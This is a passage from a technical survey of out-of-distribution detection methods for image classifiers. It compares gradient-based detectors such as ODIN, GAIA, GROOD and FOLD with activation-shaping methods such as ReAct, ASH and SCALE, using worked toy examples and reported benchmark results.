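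These experiments use the gradients of all layers together, so they cannot show which layers helped. *GradOrth* (2023), which projects gradients onto a subspace computed from ID data, compares the last layer with all layers. On ImageNet, using only the last layer lowered FPR95 by about 1.6 points with a ResNet and 1.5 with a MobileNet. The last-layer gradient of any loss on the logits is an outer product of h and a vector computed from the logits, regardless of how a detector uses it. The argument about GradNorm therefore also applies to the last-layer version of GradOrth, and a forward pass would supply everything it needs.

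Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for deeper gradients in *GradPCA*. Their detector finds the directions spanned by the average gradients of the classes and scores an input by the share of its gradient's length that lies along them. Dividing by the total length removes the quantity that GradNorm measures. By default, the detector uses the last *hidden* layer, one layer earlier than GradNorm, so the factorisation into U and V does not apply. They argue that gradients have far more dimensions than activations, while those of ID inputs stay close to a small subspace, so an unfamiliar input is less likely to fall there by chance. They also found that the best set of layers differed between models, which fits poorly with a general rule that only the last layer matters.

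In experiments by Seleznova and colleagues, detectors that use gradients had mixed results against those that use features. On a ResNetV2-50 pretrained at large scale and then trained on CIFAR-100, GradPCA had an average AUROC of 94.0% over six OOD sets. On the same network, they measured 87.9% for the method of Wu and colleagues, which was better than energy (85.5%) but worse than a nearest-neighbour detector using plain features (92.2%). Kernel principal component analysis of activations, which uses no gradients, had the best result in this comparison, at 95.4%.

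## Input gradients, attribution gradients and loss curvature

GradNorm differentiates a loss with respect to the last layer's weights W. Other detectors differentiate with respect to the pixels, the activations in the middle of the network, the feature vector h, or an artificial point placed among the feature vectors. Only a linear layer separates h from the logits, so by the chain rule, the derivative of any function of the logits with respect to h depends only on W and the logits and can be computed without a backward pass. A derivative with respect to the pixels or intermediate activations also depends on the layers in between, so it needs a backward pass.

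By this test, ODIN, its recent opposite PRO, and most of GAIA use information that h and p do not contain. GradOrth, GROOD, Gradient Short-Circuit and FOLD need only a forward pass in their standard forms, although each starts from a derivative.

### Moving the pixels: ODIN and PRO

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant proposed in 2017, passes the image through the network, divides the logits by a temperature T, and finds the most probable class c. It then backpropagates to the pixels and moves each one by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the probability of c:

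x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_c(x)).

A second forward pass gives the score, which is the MSP of x′ at the same temperature. The step raises the score of nearly every input, so it helps only if ID inputs gain more than OOD inputs do. For a small step, the gain is easy to predict:

log p_c(x′) ≈ log p_c(x) + ε ‖∇ₓ log p_c(x)‖₁.

ODIN therefore adds a bonus for long input gradients to the log of the MSP.

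PRO (perturbation-rectified OOD detection) moves the pixels in the opposite direction from ODIN. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) observed in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* that small changes to an image can reduce the classifier's confidence more when the image is OOD. PRO differentiates a score such as MSP or GEN, moves each pixel by ε in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this K times. It keeps the lowest score found, counting that of the original image. With one step on the log of the MSP, PRO subtracts the same term that ODIN adds, so if one improves detection on a given network at a given temperature, the other should generally worsen it.

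The temperature matters because of how the gradient breaks down:

∇ₓ log p_c = (1/T)(∇ₓ z_c − Σₖ pₖ ∇ₓ zₖ).

At T = 1, a confident prediction puts nearly all the weight in the sum on class c, so the two terms almost cancel and the gradient is small even if the logits change steeply with the pixels. At a high temperature, the probabilities even out and the terms no longer cancel.

With the toy classifier's two features standing in for pixels and T = 1, input A has an MSP of 0.98, and a less certain input with features (1.5, 1) has an MSP of 0.73. Moving each feature by 0.1 in ODIN's direction raises these to 0.99 and 0.80, which narrows the gap. Moving each by the same amount in PRO's direction lowers them to 0.97 and 0.64, which widens the gap. At a very high temperature, both inputs would have nearly the same gradient, because they share a predicted class and the toy classifier has no earlier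 layers. In a real network, the earlier layers make the gradients differ.

Chen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 follow the T = 1 pattern. With a standard ResNet-18 and six OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 37.2%. Applying PRO to MSP lowered this to 31.4%, while ODIN had 63.8%. Applying PRO to GEN lowered its average from 41.0% to 29.6%, slightly worse than the 27.5% of a detector based on the nearest training features. But on MNIST digits, PRO raised the FPR95 of MSP from 23.6% to 28.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute ODIN's poor result to near-OOD images, whose confidence rises while that of ID images has little room to rise.

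ODIN looks better on ImageNet, though perhaps not because it changes the input pixels. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reprints benchmark results for a ResNet-50, in which ODIN has an average AUROC of 83.6% and MSP 81.6%. Temperature scaling alone, which leaves the image unchanged, has 83.4% and a slightly better FPR95 than ODIN (53.8% against 55.4%). The two methods choose their temperatures differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the pixels, but it suggests that the effect is small.

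PRO gains most on networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs. Chen and colleagues support this with a short proof. If the highest loss the perturbation can reach averages less than E on ID inputs, and the top class is the correct one, then the lowest MSP it can reach averages more than exp(−E) on those inputs, or 0.61 for E = 0.5. This gives a lower bound on the average ID score but does not show that OOD scores fall. On one such CIFAR-10 network, PRO applied to GEN reached an FPR95 of 19.8%, compared with 42.9% for GEN alone and 30.0% for the nearest-neighbour detector. Users who have to take their network as it is cannot count on a gain this large.

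### GAIA: gradients from explanation methods

Attribution methods try to explain a classification by marking the parts of the image that influenced it. Many of them use the derivative of the predicted class's logit with respect to each unit of a *feature map*, the grid of activations that one channel of a convolutional layer produces. In *GAIA*, Chen, Li and colleagues noticed that these derivatives differ between in-distribution and OOD images, and built two detectors on the differences.

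For each channel, GAIA-Z computes the share of positions where the derivative is not exactly zero. It then combines the shares from all channels and layers by taking the square root of their summed squares. OOD images tend to have fewer zeros and therefore higher totals, so the score needs a minus sign here. In a ReLU network, a derivative is exactly zero when every path from the unit to the logit runs through an inactive unit, apart from rare cancellations. GAIA-Z thus measures how much of the network is connected to the prediction for a particular image, information that h and p do not contain.

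Chen, Li and colleagues argue that a unit with no influence on the output should receive zero importance, and that many non-zero values therefore indicate a muddled explanation. This argument does not explain why unfamiliar images should produce fewer zeros.

GAIA-A averages the derivatives within each channel and takes the absolute value. It splits the backward pass at the last feature map into an inner part, the derivative of that map with respect to an earlier one, and an output part, the derivative of Σₖ log pₖ with respect to the last map. It divides the inner part by the square root of the output part.

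The output part is close to GradNorm because Σₖ log pₖ equals −C times GradNorm's KL divergence, up to an additive constant. If the network only averages the last map over positions and then applies the linear layer, the output part depends only on W and p, but the inner part still needs the earlier layers. On the large ImageNet network that Huang and colleagues used for GradNorm, the inner part alone had an average AUROC of 84.6%, the output part alone 84.5%, and the two together 91.9%. As with GradNorm, the gain comes from combining two factors, but here only one of them can be computed from a forward pass alone.

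On that network, GAIA-A had an FPR95 of 37.4%, compared with 54.7% for GradNorm. ASH, which prunes and adjusts the activations, did better, at 32.2%, though Chen, Li and colleagues point out that it needs careful tuning. GAIA-Z did worse than GAIA-A, at 52.9%, but it did very well on CIFAR. With a ResNet-34, its FPR95 was 3.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 26.4% for the best baseline, and 29.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.5%. It had trouble with TinyImageNet, whose images resemble CIFAR's. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 on TinyImageNet was 87.1%, worse than MSP's 76.9%.

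GAIA was much less reliable in an outside test. *GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) reports a near-OOD AUROC of 85.1% for GAIA on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, below the 88.0% of MSP. GAIA's standard deviation over three training runs was 10.2 points, compared with 0.25 for MSP. Its strong CIFAR results may therefore depend on the particular trained network.

GAIA also performs worse on Vision Transformers. Chen, Li and colleagues say this is because the way these networks encode position makes attribution difficult. A simpler explanation for GAIA-Z may be that transformers commonly use smooth activation functions, whose derivatives are almost never exactly zero.

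### GradOrth and the directions of last-layer gradients

GradOrth returns to the last layer, where the gradient is an outer product ehᵀ of the error e at the logits and the features h. It first collects the features of a small ID sample, ten images per class for ImageNet. Singular value decomposition then finds the smallest set of directions that accounts for 97% of the squared length of these features. If P is the projection onto those directions, the projected gradient is e(Ph)ᵀ, and its L2 norm is

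S = ‖e‖ · ‖Ph‖.

This score is an L2 relative of GradNorm that ignores the part of the features outside the main ID directions. It is a length, although *GradOrth* illustrates it with the angle between the gradient and the subspace. Doubling h while holding e fixed doubles the score but doesn't change the angle. As with GradNorm, a high score can indicate a familiar input if the loss has a uniform target, but with a one-hot target the two factors would push the score in opposite directions.

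*GradOrth* reports lowering FPR95 by 2.7 to 8.1 points relative to strong baselines in experiments with ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 on ImageNet and DenseNet-101 on CIFAR.

The factorisation also applies when gradients are compared by direction. GradPCA, the subspace method of Seleznova and colleagues, draws on the theory of the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients. In the last layer this inner product is (e·e′)(h·h′), so it depends only on errors and features. The kernel has no such formula in deeper layers, but during training it tends to develop a block structure that follows the classes. This is why GradPCA can describe the main directions with one average gradient per class.

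### GROOD: the gradient at an artificial point

GROOD represents each class by its average feature vector, or *prototype*. This suits networks whose features cluster tightly by class, a tendency known as neural collapse. It adds one more prototype, o, for the unknown, and replaces the classifier's logits by the negative distances from h to all C + 1 prototypes. A softmax turns them into probabilities. ElAraby and colleagues then ask how the loss −log p_y for an ordinary class y would change if o moved:

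∇ₒ(−log p_y) = pₒ · (h − o) / ‖h − o‖.

The gradient points from o towards h, and its length is pₒ, the probability of the extra class. (The formula is correct for any ID label, as the surrounding text intends, but the paper prints the extra class as the label, which would make the factor pₒ − 1.) The formula does not include the network's weights, and the gradient can be computed from a forward pass and the stored prototypes.

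The final OOD score is the distance from this vector to the nearest training image's vector, so GROOD is a nearest-neighbour detector that first transforms the features. Most training images have a small pₒ, which puts their vectors close to zero, so an outlier's distance will often be close to its pₒ. That would explain why the L1 norm of the gradient alone reaches a far-OOD AUROC of 92.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.8% for the full method.

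ElAraby and colleagues test whether the gradient is necessary by scoring inputs with only the distance to o, which lowers the far-OOD AUROC to 84.3%. But pₒ also depends on the distances to all the class prototypes, so the comparison mostly shows that those distances matter. A nearest-neighbour search on the untransformed features is a fairer baseline. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reached 90.6% on near-OOD and 93.0% on far-OOD sets, compared with 91.2% and 93.8% for GROOD. The transformation helped much more with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where it raised near-OOD AUROC from 71.1% to 78.9% and far-OOD from 90.2% to 94.8%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the near-OOD result by about a point.

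GROOD's detection performance depends heavily on where o lies. By default, GROOD makes synthetic outliers by mixing an image's early activations equally with the prototype of its second most likely class. It passes the mixtures through the remaining layers and averages the resulting features. ElAraby and colleagues also tried placing o at the average of 100 images from the OOD set being tested, which a real user could not do. On CIFAR-100, this raised near-OOD AUROC from 78.9% to 85.5% and far-OOD AUROC from 84.4% to 94.8%.

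### Gradient Short-Circuit

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, use gradients to edit the features. Their premise is that some OOD inputs owe their high confidence to a few accidental activations. The method differentiates the predicted class's logit z_c with respect to the features, sets to zero the 5% of features with the largest derivatives, and computes the energy score from the changed logits. To avoid running the later layers again, it approximates these logits to first order:

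z′ ≈ z + (∂z/∂h)(h′ − h),

where h′ is the edited feature vector.

By default, the method works on the penultimate layer. If that means the vector h entering the last linear layer, the derivative of z_c with respect to h is W_c, the weight vector of class c, which is the same for every input with that prediction. The supposedly input-specific gradient then selects a fixed set of features for each class, which can be computed from the weights in advance. The approximation is also exact in this case, because the layer is linear.

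In the toy classifier, class 1 has the weights (2, 0), so the method removes the first feature. Input A becomes (0, 1), and so does B if the tie goes to class 1, which gives both an energy of 2.17. Removing half of the features is far more drastic than removing 5%, but the mechanism is the same. The features with the largest weights may be the best evidence for the class rather than accidental.

Gu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and 23.2% on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet-101, compared with 13.9% and 28.3% for the best competing detector. Several inconsistencies make these figures hard to trust. The ImageNet rows for MSP, ODIN, energy and ReAct are identical for MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, down to the standard deviations, but two different networks should give different results. The CIFAR-100 ablation also lists 25.8% for the default setting instead of 23.2%, while the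 main table lists 25.8% for a combination with ASH.

### Curvature and FOLD

The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its trace sums the curvature over all directions. Park and colleagues measured the Hessian with respect to all the network's weights, using the average loss over each dataset. The largest eigenvalues rose steadily from ID to far-OOD data:

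| Network and ID data | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

Even estimating these quantities is slow, so their detector, FOLD, uses the Hessian of the energy with respect to the features. The derivative of log Σ exp(zₖ) with respect to zₖ is pₖ, and differentiating again gives the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. Applying the chain rule through the last layer gives

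∇²ₕ = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

Its trace is

Σₖ pₖ‖Wₖ‖² − ‖Σₖ pₖWₖ‖².

This is the variance of the class weight vectors when the class is drawn with probabilities p. In the two-class case that Park and colleagues analyse, the weight vectors are w and 0, so the variance is q(1 − q)‖w‖² for a class probability q, which agrees with their proof. On the toy inputs, the trace is 0.14 for A, 2.05 for B and 2.00 for C. Higher values indicate OOD inputs, so the sign again needs reversing.

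The trace also equals half the sum of pⱼpₖ‖Wⱼ − Wₖ‖² over all pairs of classes, so uncertainty between two dog breeds with similar weight vectors raises it less than uncertainty between a dog and a truck. Without the weights, the trace would be Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), the output term in ExGrad. This simpler version did slightly better than FOLD on CIFAR-10 (both AUROCs round to 92.5%) and worse on ImageNet (84.1% against 85.7%). Adding the same vector to every row of W changes neither version, so FOLD, unlike the energy score, does not depend on the common level of the logits.

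### Why flat and steep can both mean familiar

It may seem contradictory that OOD inputs have larger curvature but smaller GradNorm scores. In fact GradNorm's loss and the energy have the same Hessian with respect to the features. Writing out the logarithms gives

KL(u ‖ p) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − (1/C) Σₖ zₖ − log C.

GradNorm's loss is the energy minus the average logit and a constant. The average logit is linear in the features, so it contributes slope but no curvature. The loss is lowest at a uniform prediction, where it is flat but curves upwards. When one class dominates, the energy almost equals that class's logit, so the loss is nearly linear. The loss is steeper but less curved at confident inputs than at undecided ones. GradNorm and the negated FOLD trace rank the toy inputs in the same order: A, C, B.

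GradNorm measures its slope with respect to the weights, so it also depends on the length of h. Switching from features to weights changes the curvature too. For the last layer's weights, the trace of the Hessian is ‖h‖² Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), which is 0.35 for A, 1.02 for B and 9.00 for C. C now has by far the largest curvature, whereas in feature space it has slightly less than B. Park and colleagues present the feature Hessian as a reliable surrogate for the full Hessian because the dataset averages follow the same trend, but this does not make the two interchangeable for individual inputs. The average feature trace also does not always rise as data gets further from the training distribution. On CIFAR-100, it was 1.39 for near-OOD data and 1.26 for far-OOD data.

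They also prove, for two Gaussian classes, that expected curvature is at least as large for OOD data as for ID data. The proof assumes that the OOD class centres are no further from the decision boundary than the ID centres, by the classifier's measure of distance, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Outliers far from the boundary would receive confident predictions and low curvature.

### Feature length and the tuning of FOLD

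A feature vector h with a large norm pushes the softmax towards certainty, so the curvature can vanish whether or not the input is familiar. To counter this, FOLD divides h by ‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1, and recomputes the logits. Except that the bias is not scaled, this is the same as giving each input its own temperature. With α = 1, only the direction of h remains, and the toy traces become 1.60 for A and 2.17 for both B and C. A's trace is now closer to those of B and C, which no longer differ from each other.

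The best α varies widely across datasets. On CIFAR-10, increasing it from 0 to 1 raised FOLD's AUROC from 89.7% to 92.5% and lowered its FPR95 from 51.4% to 29.4%. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, full normalisation cut the AUROC from 87.8% to 62.2%, while a well-chosen intermediate value gave 88.7%. Park and colleagues suggest that feature length is mostly noise on simple datasets but carries useful detail on diverse ones.

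The same normalisation helps MSP almost as much. With α = 1 on CIFAR-10, MSP reached an AUROC of 92.0% and an FPR95 of 27.8%, which is better than FOLD's. On ImageNet-200 with partial normalisation, it came within half a point of FOLD on both measures. Most of FOLD's improvement over plain MSP therefore seems to come from the per-input temperature, and little from curvature.

FOLD chooses α using validation outliers. A variant, AutoFOLD, uses only labelled ID images. It makes a pseudo-outlier by setting the correct class's logit to −∞, which redistributes the probability among the remaining classes, and picks the α that best separates the originals from their masked copies. However, each masked copy keeps the original's features and therefore their length, so the procedure cannot test whether real outliers have shorter features, although α controls how much that length counts. The masking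 can also fail outright when there are few classes. If we mask class 1 for input A, class 2 takes 99.8% of the probability and the trace drops from 0.14 to 0.02, which makes the pseudo-outlier look more familiar than A.

AutoFOLD's AUROC, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet, was 86.2%, the same as the nearest-neighbour baseline's, while FOLD's was 87.2%. The headline gains of 1.6 points in AUROC and 2.3 in FPR95 are for FOLD combined with ReAct. Without ReAct, FOLD's average FPR95 of 42.4% only matched the best baseline. On ImageNet alone, FOLD had an AUROC of 85.7%, below ReAct (87.2%) and ASH (88.7%).

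### What the extra passes cost

The table counts passes for an implementation that uses the simplifications above.

| Detector | Derivative | Passes per input | Stored in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Log MSP by pixels | 2 forward, 1 backward | Settings only |
| PRO, K steps | Chosen score by pixels | K + 1 forward, K backward | Settings only |
| GAIA | Logits or log-probabilities by inner feature maps | 1 forward, 1 backward | Nothing |
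| GradOrth, last layer | Loss by last-layer weights | 1 forward | Main ID directions |
| GROOD | Prototype loss by o | 1 forward | Prototypes and a vector per training image |
| Gradient Short-Circuit, on h | Top logit by features | 1 forward | Settings only |
| FOLD | Energy by normalised features, twice | 1 forward | α |

Gu and colleagues measured running time and memory use with a DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-100, processing one image at a time. ODIN took 3.1 times as long as MSP and used twice the memory, as expected, since it needs a second forward pass and a backward pass that keeps the intermediate activations. Energy and ReAct took only 5% and 7% longer than MSP. The nearest-neighbour detector was the slowest, at 4.6 times MSP's time, even though it doesn't use gradients.

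Gradient Short-Circuit reports that its first-order approximation cut the running time from 3.8 to 2.0 times that of MSP. If the method acts on h, the second pass that the approximation avoids is a single matrix multiplication, and neither version should take much longer than MSP. The measured version probably ran an unnecessary full backward pass.

Parameter gradients have another practical drawback, which Chen, Li and colleagues cite in favour of GAIA. Ordinary backpropagation sums the weight gradients of all the images in a batch, so getting a separate norm for each image requires processing them one by one. Gradients with respect to pixels or feature maps stay separate for each image. GradNorm and last-layer GradOrth avoid this drawback when computed from their factors.

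On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the extra passes gave no visible advantage in detection. Average AUROC over the same six OOD sets was 91.8% for PRO applied to GEN and about 89.8% for GAIA. With forward passes alone, FOLD reached 92.5%, GROOD about 92.9%, and the plain nearest-neighbour detector 92.2%.

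## Clipping, pruning and scaling activations

Gradient Short-Circuit computes a derivative, then deletes a few features and computes the energy score from the rest. Activation shaping is similar but uses no derivative. It changes the feature vector h, or in one method the last-layer weights W, then recomputes the logits and applies an ordinary score, usually energy. The extra computation is roughly one multiplication by W.

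### The rules

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, put a ceiling c on every activation:

h′ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c).

The activation ceiling c is a percentile of the activations that in-distribution (ID) data produce, and it is the same for every feature and every input. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the 90th percentile was used, which gave c = 1.0. That percentile was chosen using images of Gaussian noise as validation outliers, so no real outliers were needed.

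*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) leaves h unchanged and removes weights instead. Feature i contributes Wₖᵢhᵢ to the logit of class k. DICE averages these contributions over the training data, keeps the weights with the largest averages and sets the others to zero. Because W is fixed, each average is Wₖᵢ times the mean of hᵢ, so one mean feature vector is enough to compute them all. On ImageNet, DICE removes 70% of the weights. The ranking uses signed values, so the first weights removed are those that lower a logit the most.

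ASH, short for activation shaping, needs no training data because it takes the percentile from each input's own activations. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set every activation below the p-th percentile to zero. Let Q be the sum of the activations before pruning and Qₚ the sum of the n survivors. The variants differ in what they do with the survivors:

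- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B sets each of them to Q/n.
- ASH-S multiplies each of them by exp(r), where r = Q/Qₚ.

*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCALE, which keeps the scaling factor but removes the pruning. SCALE uses the percentile only to compute r, then multiplies the whole vector by exp(r), giving h′ = exp(r) · h.

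### One vector through each rule

Take the ten activations

h = (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2, 3),

which add up to 8. With p = 70%, the last three survive, and they add up to 6. So r = 8/6 = 1.33 and exp(r) = 3.79. Suppose there are two classes and no bias. Class 1 gives a weight of 1 to the last three features and 0 to the others. Class 2 gives 2 to the first seven and 0.5 to the last three.

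| Treatment | Last three features | Logits | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7 | 7.31 |
| ReAct, c = 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 5.5 | 5.58 |
| ASH-P | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 3 | 6.05 |
| ASH-B | 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 | 8, 4 | 8.02 |
| ASH-S | 3.79, 7.59, 11.38 | 22.8, 11.4 | 22.8 |
| SCALE | 3.79, 7.59, 11.38 | 22.8, 26.6 | 26.6 |

All three ASH variants change the prediction from class 2 to class 1 because they prune the small activations that had put class 2 ahead. SCALE keeps the order of the logits and widens the gap between them. This affects the softmax in the same way as a temperature of exp(−r), set separately for each input. FOLD's normalisation also gives each input its own temperature, but that temperature depends on the length of h, whereas r depends only on the relative sizes of the activations, so doubling every activation leaves r unchanged.

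A higher energy for one vector is meaningful only in comparison with another. The vector g = (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5) also adds up to 8, but its three largest activations add up to only 4. So r = 2 and the factor is 7.39, nearly twice the factor for h. SCALE gives the smallest factors to vectors dominated by a few large activations, even though a strong response in a few units might seem to indicate a familiar input. It can therefore only help if familiar inputs tend to have flatter vectors.

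ReAct also favours g, since clipping at 1 removes 3 from the sum of h and only 1 from the sum of g. Pruning favours h because it removes 2 from h and 4 from g.

### Why unfamiliar inputs might have different activations

Sun, Guo and Li justify clipping with a pattern they observed in the ResNet-50. Its units had similar average activations on ImageNet images, but on iNaturalist's images of plants and animals, some units were far more active on average than others, giving the distribution a long upper tail. Sun and colleagues model ID activations as draws from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, and OOD activations as draws from a wider, right-skewed one. The greater width alone makes clipping reduce activations much more. If the normal distribution has a mean of 0.5 and the ceiling is 1, clipping lowers the mean activation by 0.04 when the standard deviation is 0.5, and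 by 0.20 when it is 1.

They suggest that the pattern comes from batch normalisation, which standardises each unit using the mean and variance from training, and these are wrong for OOD images. When they recomputed these statistics from a batch of OOD images, the pattern disappeared, and AUROC on iNaturalist reached 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct and 90.0% for energy. However, the experiment normalised ID and OOD images differently, which may itself account for some of the separation. Batch normalisation also can't be the only cause, because networks with other kinds of normalisation showed similar activations. ReAct lowered the average FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalisation and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalisation.

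DICE is based on a different observation, that each class depends mainly on a small set of units, while OOD inputs also activate many others, which adds noise to the logit. If the units' contributions are independent, deleting some of them reduces the variance of the logit by the sum of their variances. Any deletion has this effect, but deleting 70% of the ImageNet weights at random made detection worse, raising FPR95 from 58.4% for plain energy to 76.3%. Deleting the weights with the smallest absolute values gave 52.8%, and DICE gave 34.8%.

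Pruning by absolute value keeps the large negative weights, which DICE deletes, so much of DICE's advantage may come from removing negative contributions. Sun and Li also report a clear gain on CIFAR-100 from deleting only the lowest-ranked 10% of weights. The gap between the average top logits of ID and OOD inputs grew from 6.67 to 7.36, so the gain does not come only from reduced noise.

Djurisic and colleagues conjecture that large networks produce redundant features and that ASH cleans them up, but they publicly call for better explanations in their paper. In one experiment, they pruned 65% of the activations and replaced the remaining activations with random numbers between 0 and 10. The FPR95 was 45.4%, still well below the energy score's 58.4%. Knowing which units are most active must therefore provide information, regardless of how active they are.

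### Pruning or scaling?

ReAct clips the largest activations and ASH removes the smallest, yet both improve detection. To explain this, Xu and colleagues studied the pruning and scaling steps of ASH-S separately.

They assume that activations follow a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, and that its mean divided by its standard deviation, μ/σ, is higher for ID inputs. The largest activations then make up a smaller share of the total for ID inputs, so r is larger and scaling widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. For the same reason, pruning removes a larger share of the total from ID inputs, which narrows the gap. The same contrast appears between g and h above, where g corresponds to the ID input.

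Their proof uses an approximation that is accurate only when a factor called C(p) is small compared with μ/σ, although the result is supposed to hold when C(p) is large. But the approximation is unnecessary. Write γ for μ/σ, and φ and Φ for the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. For any cutoff above zero, the expected share is

Qₚ/Q ≈ (1 − p)(γ + C(p)) / (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)),

and this falls as γ rises. With p = 85%, C(p) is 1.55, so the share is 44% for γ = 0.5 and 35% for γ = 1. The corresponding scaling factors are 9.6 and 16.9.

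Xu and colleagues then tested pruning alone, scaling alone and ASH at a range of percentiles. Up to p = 85%, AUROC rose with p for scaling and fell for pruning, with ASH in between. Above 85%, scaling also got worse. They attribute this partly to a fall in C(p), but C(p) keeps rising under their own formula. They also note that only about 100 of the 2,048 activations are left to determine r at p = 95%, which is a more convincing explanation.

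At p = 85% on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, a ResNet-50 gave these results:

| Score | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 68.6% | 75.9% | 38.4% | 89.5% |
| ReAct | 66.8% | 77.4% | 26.3% | 93.7% |
| ASH-S | 62.0% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 96.5% |
| SCALE | 59.8% | 81.4% | 16.5% | 96.5% |

Dropping the pruning helped on near-OOD data and made hardly any difference on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet-101, it lowered the average FPR95 from 15.1% to 12.6%, and on CIFAR-100 from 41.4% to 39.0%. But ASH-S remained slightly better on Textures with ImageNet as ID, at 10.9% against 11.9%.

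Djurisic and colleagues' results contradict the claim that pruning is harmful by itself. With the same architecture, they found that pruning alone was better than plain energy on average over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| ASH-P, p = 60% | 50.3% | 89.0% |
| ASH-S with factor r, p = 90% | 36.7% | 92.3% |
| ASH-B, p = 90% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
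| ASH-S with factor exp(r), p = 90% | 22.8% | 95.1% |
| ASH-B, p = 65% | 22.7% | 95.1% |

Pruning alone also improved the averages on a MobileNet and on both CIFAR datasets. The choice of OOD sets explains at most part of the disagreement, because pruning alone helped on iNaturalist and Textures, which both studies used. But in both studies, scaling accounts for most of the gain, and the exponential makes a large difference. Xu and colleagues also ran SCALE on the four sets behind this table and got an FPR95 of 20.1%.

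ASH-B fits their account less well. Setting each survivor to Q/n is the same as replacing the survivors with their average and multiplying by r. So at p = 90%, the only difference between ASH-B and the ASH-S row that uses the factor r is that ASH-B evens out the survivors, and ASH-B's FPR95 is nine points lower. Evening out the survivors removes the unusually large activations that ReAct clips, and this seems to help in addition to scaling.

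Scaling can also do harm. With CIFAR-100 as ID and Places365 as OOD, energy had an FPR95 of 79.2%, SCALE 85.0% and ASH-S 85.9%.

### What the ratio takes for granted

The ratio r measures how evenly the activations are spread only if none of them is negative, which is true of ResNet features because they come out of a ReLU. In that case, r is at least 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − p) when all activations are equal. For p = 85%, the maximum is 6.7, so the factor exp(r) lies between 2.7 and nearly 800.

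Vision Transformers usually end in a normalisation layer that lets features be negative. Give the small activations of h a minus sign:

(0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4, −0.5, −0.5, 1, 2, 3).

The three largest still add up to 6, but the total is now 4, so they make up "150%" of it. The ratio r falls from 1.33 to 0.67 and the factor from 3.79 to 1.95. If we change the leading 0 to −10, r becomes −1 and the factor 0.37, so the method shrinks the logits. More activity outside the top three raised r when the features were non-negative, but here it lowers r because negative and positive values cancel.

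The denominator can cause worse trouble when it is close to zero. If seven of ten features equal −2 and the other three equal −0.1, 0 and 0.2, the top three add up to 0.1 and all ten add up to −13.9, so r = −139 and the factor is practically zero. Changing −0.1 to −0.3 makes the top three add up to −0.1 and all ten add up to −14.1, so r = 141 and the factor is about 10⁶¹.

The other rules also treat negative features oddly. ReAct sets an upper limit on activations but no lower limit, so it leaves large negative activations unchanged. ASH ranks activations by value rather than by magnitude, so it removes strongly negative features even though they may affect the logits more than some of the features it keeps. Djurisic and colleagues chose this deliberately, reasoning that a ReLU either follows the shaped layer or has already removed the negative values.

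Energy's dependence on the common level of the logits also affects SCALE and ReAct. Subtracting 1 from every weight in the example changes no probability, but the logits for h become −2 and −1. SCALE then lowers the energy from −0.69 to −3.77, and ReAct raises it from −0.69 to 0.58, whereas each did the opposite before. Sun and colleagues assume in their proof that the weights of each class have a positive sum, and they justify this by noting that adding a constant to W leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding the constant does change the energy, however, and they report that it improved detection in practice.

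Results depend on the percentile, and one that suits one network may not suit another. For ReAct on the ResNet-50, the 90th percentile gave an FPR95 of 31.4%, the 80th gave 41.5%, and the 65th gave 74.6%, which is much worse than no clipping. For ASH-S, p = 90% cut the average FPR95 by 36 points on the ResNet-50 but by only two on a VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Raising p to 99% lowered the VGG-16's average FPR95 from 52.1% to 41.5% but raised the ResNet-50's from 22.8% to 40.5%.

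ASH-S also needs to compute its percentile cutoff separately for each input. With one cutoff for all inputs, computed from the training data at p = 90%, its FPR95 on the ResNet-50 was 54.7%.

### Classification accuracy

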